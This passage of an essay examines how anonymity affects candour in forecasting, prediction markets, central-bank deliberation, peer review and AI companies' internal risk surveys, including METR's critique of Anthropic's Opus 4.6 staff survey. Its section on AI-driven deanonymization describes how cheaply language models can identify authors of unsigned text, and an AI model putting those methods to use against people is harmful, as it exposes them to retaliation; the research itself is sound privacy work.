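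People can also discard pseudonyms. Someone with a bad record can start again under a new name, or open many accounts and advertise the best one. If someone guesses the results of five coin tosses from each of ten accounts, there is a 27% chance that at least one account gets all five right. With 100 accounts, the chance is 96%. A record is worth trusting only if it is long, or if the platform makes it hard for one person to hold several accounts. The platform could do that by privately checking identities, but it would then know everyone's name.

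The success of bots complicates the case for protecting forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A company can therefore use a bot to forecast a public event without putting anyone's career at risk. But it can't use a bot to learn about a test result that a frightened employee has seen and nobody has written down.

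Expert panels work differently because the organiser chooses the members. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions about AI progress to experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions. The Institute can compare these groups without publishing each person's answers, though panellists may reveal their own. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and published several of his forecasts, along with how wrong they were, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

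### Insiders in prediction markets

Traders in prediction markets make or lose money depending on whether their forecasts are right. If a share costs 10 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, a buyer makes 90 cents when it does. The price works as a rough probability, and people with private information have a strong reason to trade on it. Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*, calls betting by insiders "ethically repulsive" but also one of the advantages of such markets over more conventional forecasting methods.

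Exchanges differ in how much they know about their traders. Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, checks customers' legal identities. According to GBH (2026), Kalshi publicly named and suspended an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast in February 2026 and reported him to federal regulators. He had traded about $4,000 on markets related to the star and had "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes. He was fined $20,000 (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*).

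On Polymarket, the exchange studied in most of the research on insiders, people have traded from cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone can see a wallet's trades, but not who owns it. A wallet with years of trades is a pseudonym with a record that readers can judge and its owner has reason to protect. A new wallet that makes one bet and disappears also hides its owner, but it leaves readers almost nothing to judge it by.

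OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report summarised by Gizmodo. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video model Sora. *Slashdot's OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired as reporting that, in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history were used to bet $309,486 on the right outcome.

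Someone watching the market in those 40 hours could have guessed that a launch was near, so hiding traders' identities seems to have brought out private information. But OpenAI was about to announce that information anyway, and whoever took the other side of the bets lost money. The flagged bets concerned launches and other company news, not whether a model was safe. The question "Is this model dangerous?" lacks the clear answer and deadline that markets need.

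Insiders can also do harm beyond taking other traders' money. Betting on a delay gives an employee a reason to cause one, and betting on a launch gives them a reason to keep quiet about a flaw. Rivals can infer inside information from the prices. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events and warned that armed forces and intelligence agencies could watch insiders' bets in real time.

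Pseudonyms have not always kept traders' identities hidden. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 in 13 Polymarket trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Authorities have since accused a Google security engineer of making more than $1 million on Polymarket with inside information about what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026).

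It is unclear how common such trading is. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six new wallets that made about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran in the hours before it happened. Their wider study found more than 210,000 suspicious bets over two years, which won nearly 70% of the time and made about $143 million, according to *Columbia Law School's Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. But profitability was one of the signs they used to identify suspicious bets, so the high win rate partly reflects how they selected the bets.

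Another analysis suggests that insiders are a small part of what makes the prices informative. *Information Leakage at Population Scale (2026)* summarises a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of all 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of the accounts, or some 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. The researchers identified only 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information. Even if all of these were among the 54,000, they would make up less than 4% of that group. These counts don't measure how much each account moved the price, but they are some evidence that a market can be accurate mainly because of skilled outsiders.

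Insiders may even make prices less accurate in the long run. In *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, Dubach argues that other traders leave when they expect to lose to someone with inside knowledge, and that their departure cancels out the accuracy gained. This is a prediction from economic theory, and the post doesn't measure the net effect. Insider trading is suspected in small markets as well as large ones. *ForesightFlow (2026)* lists eight suspected episodes, in markets with between $148,000 and $2.57 billion in trades.

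A winning long-shot bet is weak evidence of insider trading, because some bettors will always get lucky. After a *New York Times* story raised questions about a trader's successful bets on Senate elections, Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, looked at the trader's wider history and found that it pointed to other explanations. Keeping a lasting pseudonym protected the trader, because it left a history to check that a disposable wallet would not have.

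An AI company could get some of the benefit by running an internal prediction market, where staff could use what they know without breaching a duty. The company would still have to decide whether managers could see who was betting against the official schedule.

### Superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders

Todd compares forecasters over 18 months of unusually fast AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and you would have forecast well by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

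| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
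| When AI will solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

These results don't show whether giving their names makes forecasters more accurate, because nobody varied that and the groups differ in almost everything else. The company leaders, who came closest, spoke under their own names, in front of investors, with an obvious interest in sounding optimistic. But they could also see unreleased models, and they chose what to predict and when, while panellists answered questions that someone else had set. Superforecasters had earned their records on geopolitics. The leaders' commercial optimism may also have happened to cancel out a mistake that nearly everyone else was making, and in a slower period it would have led them to overestimate progress.

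The questions are not independent either. Most of them depended on whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024, so anyone who got that right would do well on many questions.

The ranking also depends on how one scores it. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and found that only one had come true. The misses included predictions by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. The site counts a forecast as wrong if it misses its deadline, whereas Todd gives leaders credit for being only somewhat early. Five forecasts are also a very small sample, and the site chose them because they were prominent.

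People who sign their forecasts sometimes correct them without any pressure from a platform. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March 2026 that predictions she had published in January already looked much too conservative. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace their own scenario had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Both cases show that signing a forecast needn't make people defensive, but they don't show how common such corrections are, because forecasters who don't want to revisit their predictions don't publish articles about them.

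### Harms that scores can't reach

Scoring works best on questions that resolve often and soon, and questions about the most serious AI risks do neither. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this year at 1% and another at 0.1%. If nothing happens, they score 0.0002 and 0.000002, a difference too small to matter on a leaderboard. If the catastrophe happens, they score 1.96 and 2.00, although one of them thought it ten times as likely. Asking more questions doesn't help much, because even if the first forecaster is right to put 50 separate risks at 1% each, there is a 61% chance that none of them occurs.

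Prediction markets do no better, because nobody expects to collect winnings after a large enough disaster. If the harm is decades away, the forecaster may have retired or abandoned the account before the forecast can be scored, and a score that late can't make anyone more careful today.

A safety team wants to know what will happen if the company releases a model, so its forecasts are conditional. If a warning stops the release, no one can score it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it is still unclear how well this carries over to conditional ones.

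Trusting forecasters on harder questions because of their record on easier ones is risky, since predicting when a model will pass a test is a different skill from predicting what people will do with it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people earned excellent reputations by predicting what AI would be able to do, but that the future now depends more on politics, economics and culture, where their record is worse.

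A company can still score part of the judgment by asking staff to forecast, under pseudonyms if they prefer, the result of a dangerous-capability test before it is run. It could check the forecasts within days. After a year it would know whose expectations about its models tend to be right, though not whether those people are any better at judging how much harm a given result implies.

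## When identities are exposed by decision, leak or re-identification

A user name on a forecasting site, or a promise by an editor or employer to withhold a name, protects people only until someone identifies them. Such exposures can serve as natural experiments, because people who thought their words were private may speak differently once they learn they weren't. The most closely studied case comes from the US Federal Reserve.

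### The central bank's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which has 19 members, sets US interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. They reused the tapes but first typed up the recordings, and they kept the transcripts. Members believed the recordings were erased, and most learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the committee to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for new ones.

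The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Members had never been anonymous to each other, but from November 1993 they knew that outsiders would eventually read their exact words with their names attached. In reputation models, people in this position prepare harder, which economists call *discipline*, and may also become less willing to stand out, which they call *conformity*.

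Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. In the policy discussion, members spoke 30% more words after 1993 and asked 29% fewer questions. But a simple comparison of the years before and after the disclosure would be misleading, because the economy had also changed and staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections.

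The researchers therefore compared members with each other. Newcomers have more to prove than veterans, whose ability outsiders can already judge, so publicity should change newcomers' behaviour more. In slightly simplified notation, the comparison was:

y = α + δ + ηE + φ(T × E) + ε

Here y measures how a member spoke at a meeting, α captures that member's usual habits, and δ covers anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. E is the member's years of experience in the central bank, T is 1 after the disclosure and 0 before it, and ε is random error. The key coefficient is φ, which measures how much the effect of an extra year of experience changed after the disclosure. When y was the count of numbers a member cited in discussing the economy, φ was −0.21. The count for a newcomer therefore rose by about 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 per meeting relative to a colleague with 20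 more years of experience, or roughly half of the earlier average.

The researchers measured preparation by members' use of numbers and by the share of their speech that dealt with data. To measure conformity, they used software that sorts words into topics according to which words tend to appear together. They then checked how many topics each member covered and how closely these matched the committee's average. They also used an earlier researcher's record of when members had spoken against Greenspan's proposals to estimate how likely each member was to be agreeing with him at each meeting, based on the topics the member discussed.

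The effects differed between the two main parts of the committee's meetings. Members spent weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed a decision and the others responded. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience.

| Measure | Economy discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
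| Share of speech about data | +24% | No clear change |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear change | +9% |
| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have come better prepared, but they took less part in the debate about what to do. To decide which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues calculated an influence score, using a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member scored highly if others later discussed the same topics, especially if those members were influential themselves. After the disclosure, newcomers' influence on the committee's next meeting rose by 1% to 6% relative to veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. The researchers concluded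 that newcomers' extra preparation added more information than their caution took away.

That conclusion depends heavily on the influence score, which measures what people talked about, not whether they were right. A newcomer who was good at guessing what Greenspan wanted to discuss next would also look influential. Hansen and colleagues accept that their finding doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved.

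One of their own checks also weakens the evidence on preparation. They repeated the analysis as if the disclosure had happened in October 1990, when nothing had changed. As they had hoped, they found almost no statistically detectable effects, but newcomers' use of numbers in the economy discussion rose by about 48% relative to veterans, the same as after the real disclosure. The estimate is imprecise enough that this rise could be due to chance, and the other signs of preparation moved in the opposite direction, but it still makes the rise after the real disclosure less convincing.

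### The case of the vanishing dissents

Critics of the disclosure point to the committee's votes. Governors voted against the majority 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993, according to *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020). That is about 5.5 dissents a year before the disclosure and one every five years after it. Dissents by regional presidents fell from about 4.6 a year to 3.6.

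Calomiris and Mamaysky argue that governors now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. They also cite Cannon's finding that governors sounded more positive when the economy was doing well before 1993, but that this relationship reversed afterwards. The presidents' tone remained a useful guide to the economy. The public gained a fuller record of the meetings, but the governors' remarks in it may have become less informative.

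But the disclosure may not be the main reason governors stopped dissenting. Greenspan may have become more dominant over the same years, particularly among the governors, who worked in the same buildings and whom he could meet one by one before a vote. New appointments also changed who the governors were. These explanations are hard to separate from the effect of the transcripts with only a count of votes before and after 1993.

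Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out all the governors except Greenspan. The evidence for better preparation is therefore clearest among the presidents, who went on dissenting, while the evidence for conformity in votes comes from the governors, so both sides could be right about different people. The text analysis showed no clear change in the whole committee's tendency to agree with Greenspan. The shift among newcomers was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used the hand-coded record of dissent directly.

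The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of publicity without the conformity it can cause. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of its meeting and reads out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. A safety panel could similarly ask members for signed written assessments and keep their discussion confidential. One risk is that members may mislead each other in private, as some did in the Zurich committee experiment when an observer would see how each of them had voted.

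### The ICLR leak

Outsiders could not read what FOMC members had said until five years later. By contrast, thousands of reviewers at an AI conference lost their anonymity in November 2025, while they could still change their scores.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest AI conferences. It posts submitted papers and their reviews online but keeps the reviewers' names confidential. An *area chair* oversees each paper's reviewers and writes a summary judgment. The process runs on a website called OpenReview, where a software flaw let outsiders look up the hidden names. The organisers published a detailed timeline (ICLR, 2025). The times below are US Eastern.

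| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early November | The flaw appears as authors begin to answer their reviews |
| 11 November | Earliest date on which, according to reports, someone may have exploited it |
| 27 November, 10:09 | ICLR learns of the flaw, and OpenReview fixes it within about an hour |
| 27 November, 12:09 | ICLR learns that data on 10,000 submissions is circulating |
| 27 November, 16:30 | ICLR stops reviewers from editing their reviews |
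| 28 November, 05:30 | ICLR finds that one commenter has publicly named the reviewers of 600 papers |
| 28 November, 21:30 | OpenReview finishes restoring the earlier reviews and scores |
| 28 November, 23:00 | ICLR finishes assigning new area chairs |

The data covered authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 papers. ICLR said this was 45% of the conference, although 10,000 is about half of the 19,525 valid submissions it later counted.

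ICLR almost immediately heard of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. Its investigation also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. In a later review of the process, ICLR reported that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores.

ICLR's organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable. Instead, they restored every review and score to its state before authors had begun to reply, and gave each paper to a new area chair whose name had not leaked. The new chairs read the existing discussion and judged how it would probably have ended. Restoring the scores undid any changes made because of a bribe or a threat, but also those made because an author had given a reviewer a good answer. ICLR banned the person who spread the names and rejected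 papers by authors and reviewers who had tried to collude.

### What the leak shows about retaliation

The leak is strong evidence that some people will pressure reviewers once they know who the reviewers are. But most of the behaviour ICLR described was an attempt to change a decision rather than revenge for a past review. People had a reason to threaten or bribe reviewers because the reviewers could still change their scores.

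Someone trying to influence an ICLR decision would often need to persuade only one reviewer. Scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of two, and many papers have averages close to the level needed for acceptance. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that the decision would flip for about 30% of papers if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper moved their score by a single step.

The timing also helps explain why the leak led to reports of harm when the *BMJ*'s naming of reviewers led to almost none. The *BMJ*'s reviewers knew in advance that they would be named and could decline, whereas ICLR's reviewers had no choice and their names came out all at once in a competitive field. But ICLR didn't publish how many people were threatened or offered money. It had more than 18,000 reviewers, so even serious incidents could have involved a very small share of them.

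The same flaw did less damage at ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language technology. In the service's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), the organisers explained that reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews before the leak, so outsiders had few left to influence. They replaced exposed area chairs or senior area chairs on nine papers, partly to protect them from retaliation for a negative verdict, although they had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names. They also promised new reviewers for any resubmitted paper whose earlier reviewers' names had leaked.

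Other conferences relied on rules of conduct. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* treats any use or sharing of the leaked names as a serious violation, and ICML's *To Our Reviewers* (2025) warned against harassment and misuse of information. These rules can deter researchers who want to publish at these conferences again but do little to deter outsiders, who were responsible for many of the incidents at ICLR.

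### Why it does not measure the effect on quality

We can learn very little from the leak about whether people review better when their names are hidden. Reviewers wrote their original reviews before the flaw existed, when they expected to remain unnamed, so the leak can't have affected how carefully they wrote them. At most, it could have affected the discussion and any changes to the scores.

Even those effects are hard to measure. Exposure wasn't random, so comparing exposed reviewers with similar reviewers whose names stayed hidden could be misleading. Some people may also have known the names for two weeks before the organisers learned of the leak. ICLR then restored the scores and changed the area chairs for all papers, including those outside the leaked data, so we can't tell from the final decisions what would have happened if it had done nothing.

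ICLR found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the remedy had worked. The similarity offers some reassurance that the new area chairs did not make unusual decisions, but it doesn't show that they accepted the right papers, or how many decisions the bribes and threats would have changed.

The leak also prompted research on whether it matters if reviewers can find out who wrote a paper. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this using the ICLR 2026 records. Papers from prestigious institutions received higher scores, and the advantage was slightly larger, by less than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, when the authors had already posted the paper online under their names. These results are evidence about bias towards famous authors, but they don't show whether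 reviewers become more cautious when their own names are known.

### Publishing reviews without names

Conferences can make reviewers somewhat more accountable by publishing reviews without the reviewers' names. Readers can then criticise a careless review without knowing who wrote it. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in August and September 2025, so the answers do not reflect the leak.

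About half of respondents said they had more incentive to write a good review when it might become public, while 15% disagreed. But about a third were afraid that someone would work out who they were. 80% said publication did not change how critical they were, 12% said it made them more critical, and 6% said it made them less critical. Among those with the strongest fear of being identified, 26% said they became less critical and 17% more. For this group, publishing the review seems to have some of the same effect as publishing the reviewer's name.

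These are people's own accounts of their behavior. Rao and colleagues also had an AI model assess reviews of accepted papers at two conferences. ICLR 2023 published the reviews of every paper while reviewing was under way, whereas NeurIPS 2022 published them only after the decisions, and for rejected papers only if the authors agreed. The model judged 88% of the factual statements in ICLR's reviews correct, compared with 81% at NeurIPS. ICLR's reviews also covered slightly more of each paper's contributions (48% compared with 46%), but the two sets of reviews did not clearly differ in how well reviewers supported their criticisms.

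The difference in correctness is large enough to take seriously, but openness may not have caused it. The conferences differed in their organisers and their arrangements for discussion. The method of checking may also have favoured ICLR. Authors often revise a paper to deal with a criticism, so an accurate criticism can look false beside the final version. The researchers therefore let the model read the authors' replies, and counted a criticism as correct if the authors said they had made the change. ICLR's authors replied more often, so more of its reviewers' statements may have been counted as correct for this reason.

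In the open comments, 61 respondents suggested naming all reviewers, or at least the worst offenders. Even unsigned, published reviews give anyone who wants to identify reviewers a large collection of text to work from.

### Working out who wrote a text

Until recently, identifying the author of an unsigned text usually took a skilled investigator many hours. AI models have made it much faster and cheaper. In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, then used AI models with web search to link six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

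If an interview is linked to a publication with several authors, some doubt remains about which of them gave it, but some of the six publications were theses, which have only one author. The interviews contained remarks that participants might not want colleagues to read, including criticism of collaborators and doubts about their own technical skills. When Li told Anthropic about the problem, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Participants may have agreed without realising how easily someone could identify them.

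A larger study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026), started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI system to work out who the users were. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), misidentified 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

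The success rate would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide, because these users had chosen to reveal their names and may have been careless about other details. In a harder test, the researchers tried to match people's accounts across different film discussion groups on Reddit. When they accepted only matches that were about 99% reliable, they matched 2.8% of the accounts. People reveal much less about themselves when they discuss only films than when they discuss their jobs.

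Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify scientists in the Anthropic interviews. They identified nine of the 33 who had discussed their past research, with two apparent mistakes. They judged the matches themselves because nobody had published the correct answers. Even so, in both studies, about a quarter of the scientists who discussed their research in enough detail to attempt a match were identifiable.

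Peer reviews contain a different kind of clue, because conference reviewers have often submitted papers of their own. In *ECHO* (October 2026), Wang and Luo tested whether AI could match an unsigned review to the reviewer's own paper. They used 298 reviews from a publisher that normally prints reviewers' names, so they could hide the names and still check the answers. For each review, the system ranked typically about 414 possible papers from the same broad field.

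The system ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%. Random guessing would have achieved 0.5% and 5.3%. With OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra model, the share of correct first guesses rose to 56.4%. A match identifies a paper, not necessarily a person, but it narrows hundreds of possible reviewers to a few co-authors.

These exact rates may not hold at large conferences, which have thousands of submissions instead of hundreds. The system also compared reviews with authors' replies to criticism, and in this collection Wang and Luo could confirm that the reviewer had personally written the reply. At a conference, several co-authors may write a reply together, which would hide each person's style.

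Paraphrasing a review doesn't do much to hide who wrote it. When an AI model rewrote the reviews in neutral academic English, the share of correct first guesses fell from 34.6% to 20.5%, but the right paper was still in the top ten about half the time. Paraphrasing removed much of the reviewer's style but left the technical content almost unchanged, and the methods experts mention and the problems they notice reveal a great deal about them.

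### Free-text answers in small groups of experts

A team of safety researchers is much smaller than a set of 414 papers, which makes each member easier to find. Suppose 16 employees each write a comment in a survey, and someone has other writing by all of them for comparison. Wang and Luo's main results imply that, if the other 15 employees were a random draw from a pool like the one in their study, the system would pick the right author at least 60% of the time, compared with 6% for a random guess. The rate is so high because even when the system ranks the right author tenth among 414, probably none of the nine people ranked higher is in the group of 16.

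This is a rough calculation. The real rate could be lower, because survey comments are usually shorter than reviews and people in the same team write about similar things. But unlike the AI system, a manager knows who ran which test and who complained about it in a meeting, and reads messages from the same people every day.

People can also suffer retaliation because of a wrong guess. About one in ten of the names the AI system gave for Hacker News users was wrong. If a manager trusts such a system, an employee could lose a promotion over a comment someone else wrote, and might never learn why.

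Hard garbling does not protect people who explain their "yes" in a comment box, because the software can't invent a convincing reason for the "yes" answers it adds. An explanation therefore reveals that the person really answered "yes". A company that wants deniable answers should leave out the comment box, or collect comments in a separate form that nobody can connect to the recorded answers.

Removing specific details would protect authors better than rewriting their sentences, but a warning often depends on those details. "Someone is worried about the biology tests" is safer for its author than an account of which test went wrong and how, but much less useful to the people deciding what to do. As a compromise, a trusted reader outside the management chain could see the full comments, pass on only what the decision-maker needs, and go back to the author with questions. The company should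 then describe the comments as confidential rather than anonymous.

The risk also grows with time. Li notes that more of the interviewed scientists may become identifiable as they publish further papers and AI models improve. Comments in an old staff survey carry the same risk, so a company that promises to keep them confidential should also decide how soon to delete the originals.

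## Internal risk surveys at AI companies

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 and could link their answers to them. It questioned five who had given alarming answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the danger threshold. METR later reviewed the survey and saw its questions, so outsiders know more than usual about how it worked.

### Why 16 opinions carried so much weight

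Anthropic's safety policy at the time set a threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had used automated tests to show that its models were below it, since a model that fails at a few hours of research work can't replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One test required it to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, and the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental *scaffold* (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

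Such tests could no longer rule out that a model could do a researcher's job. But passing them doesn't prove that it can, because the job includes weeks of vaguely defined work, so Anthropic fell back on its staff's impressions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a survey that asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many "yes" answers from most of the company's research areas.

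Several of the five who said "likely" or "already" had given other answers inconsistent with that view. Some doubted that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help, and some said it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

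Anthropic also wrote that some respondents believed Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher if the scaffolding were powerful enough, a view the published zero leaves out. That view is consistent with the zero only if they expected such scaffolding to be more than three months away.

For earlier models, Anthropic had surveyed its heaviest users. This time it included people from general research and infrastructure roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

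### What METR objected to

METR reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic relied on the survey and graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem adds real doubt but does not change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical problems.

| Problem | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The most reassuring answer on offer was "under 50%" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
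| AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a person who never directly answered as a "no" | Significant |
| Only people with alarming answers received a follow-up | Minor |
| The title and wording could steer people towards ruling the risk out | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 2% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 45%, and Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

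The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and staff read in its opening line that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but thought the framing might lead them to understate what the model could do. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people tend to agree with an audience whose view they know. Removing names from the form wouldn't fix the framing, because anonymous respondents would read the same label.

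Staff may also overrate a model. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by about 40 percentage points. If Anthropic's employees made the same mistake, the reassuring wording might have partly offset it. Nobody knows how large either effect was.

The miscounted answer came from one of the five people Anthropic had contacted. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the person never said the chance was under 50%. METR's more accurate summary was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR wrote a second version of its review without this criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, which describes the report as METR received it.

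METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. Anthropic had to decide in February, before the evidence from those months of public use was available.

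### Correcting a mistake or losing a warning

Because the answers were traceable, Anthropic could ask some people why they had contradicted themselves. With an anonymous form, it could still have seen the contradictions, but it would have had to accept five doubtful warnings as written or discard them on a guess.

People who know that the company can trace their answers may tick "unlikely" from the start, and a follow-up that contacts only those who raised concerns will miss them. The follow-up conversation may also push people to back down, though METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw.

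Following up only the alarming answers can bias the result even if nobody feels any pressure, because it can lower the count of warnings but never raise it. Suppose three of the 16 respondents think the model could meet the threshold, and everyone has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 2.4 of those three and 2.6 of the other 13 will give a warning, for a total of five. The follow-up corrects the 2.6 false alarms but misses the 0.6 people, on average, who wrongly said "unlikely", so the final count averages 2.4 instead of three.

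In that example, though, two or three people would normally stand by their warning, and Anthropic reported that nobody did. Anthropic's account is easier to believe if the question was confusing and hardly anyone thought the threshold was within reach. If each person had a 20% chance of misreading the question and raising a false alarm, at least five of 16 would do so about one time in five. But a question that confused five people may well have confused some of the other 11 too, and Anthropic didn't report asking them.

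### A follow-up that could tell the difference

In a group of 16, the simplest remedy is to ask everyone the same follow-up questions, which would have taken 11 more conversations. In a larger survey, the company could choose respondents for follow-up at random before anyone looked at the answers. Being contacted would then be routine, and colleagues could not infer from it what a person had said. The company should publish the counts from before and after the follow-up, as Anthropic did in its system card.

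To measure pressure, the company could also vary who asks. A colleague would question half of the sample and an outside interviewer the other half, using the same script. The outside interviewer would give the company only the revised answers, without names. Both interviewers should uncover misunderstandings, so if people withdrew more warnings when they spoke to the colleague, that would suggest they felt pressure. Changes from "unlikely" to "likely" would show how many warnings the company would miss if it followed up only with people who had answered "likely".

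Finding enough people would be difficult. Suppose 60% withdraw their warnings when the outsider follows up and 80% do when the colleague does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need about 80 people in each half who had first given an alarming answer. Anthropic had five in total. Several companies would have to pool their surveys, or one company would have to combine surveys from many releases. A single company can still make its follow-up fair without measuring how unfair the old one was.

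Companies could probably avoid some of the misunderstandings by defining the threshold on the form and testing whether people understand it before asking for their judgment. The Bangladesh garment survey similarly tested workers' understanding of hard garbling.

### What changed in later system cards

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One respondent thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding.

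| Model | Staff surveyed | Thought it could replace an entry-level researcher, now or within three months | Who received a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 5 at first, 0 in the published conclusion | The five |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 5 | Nobody |

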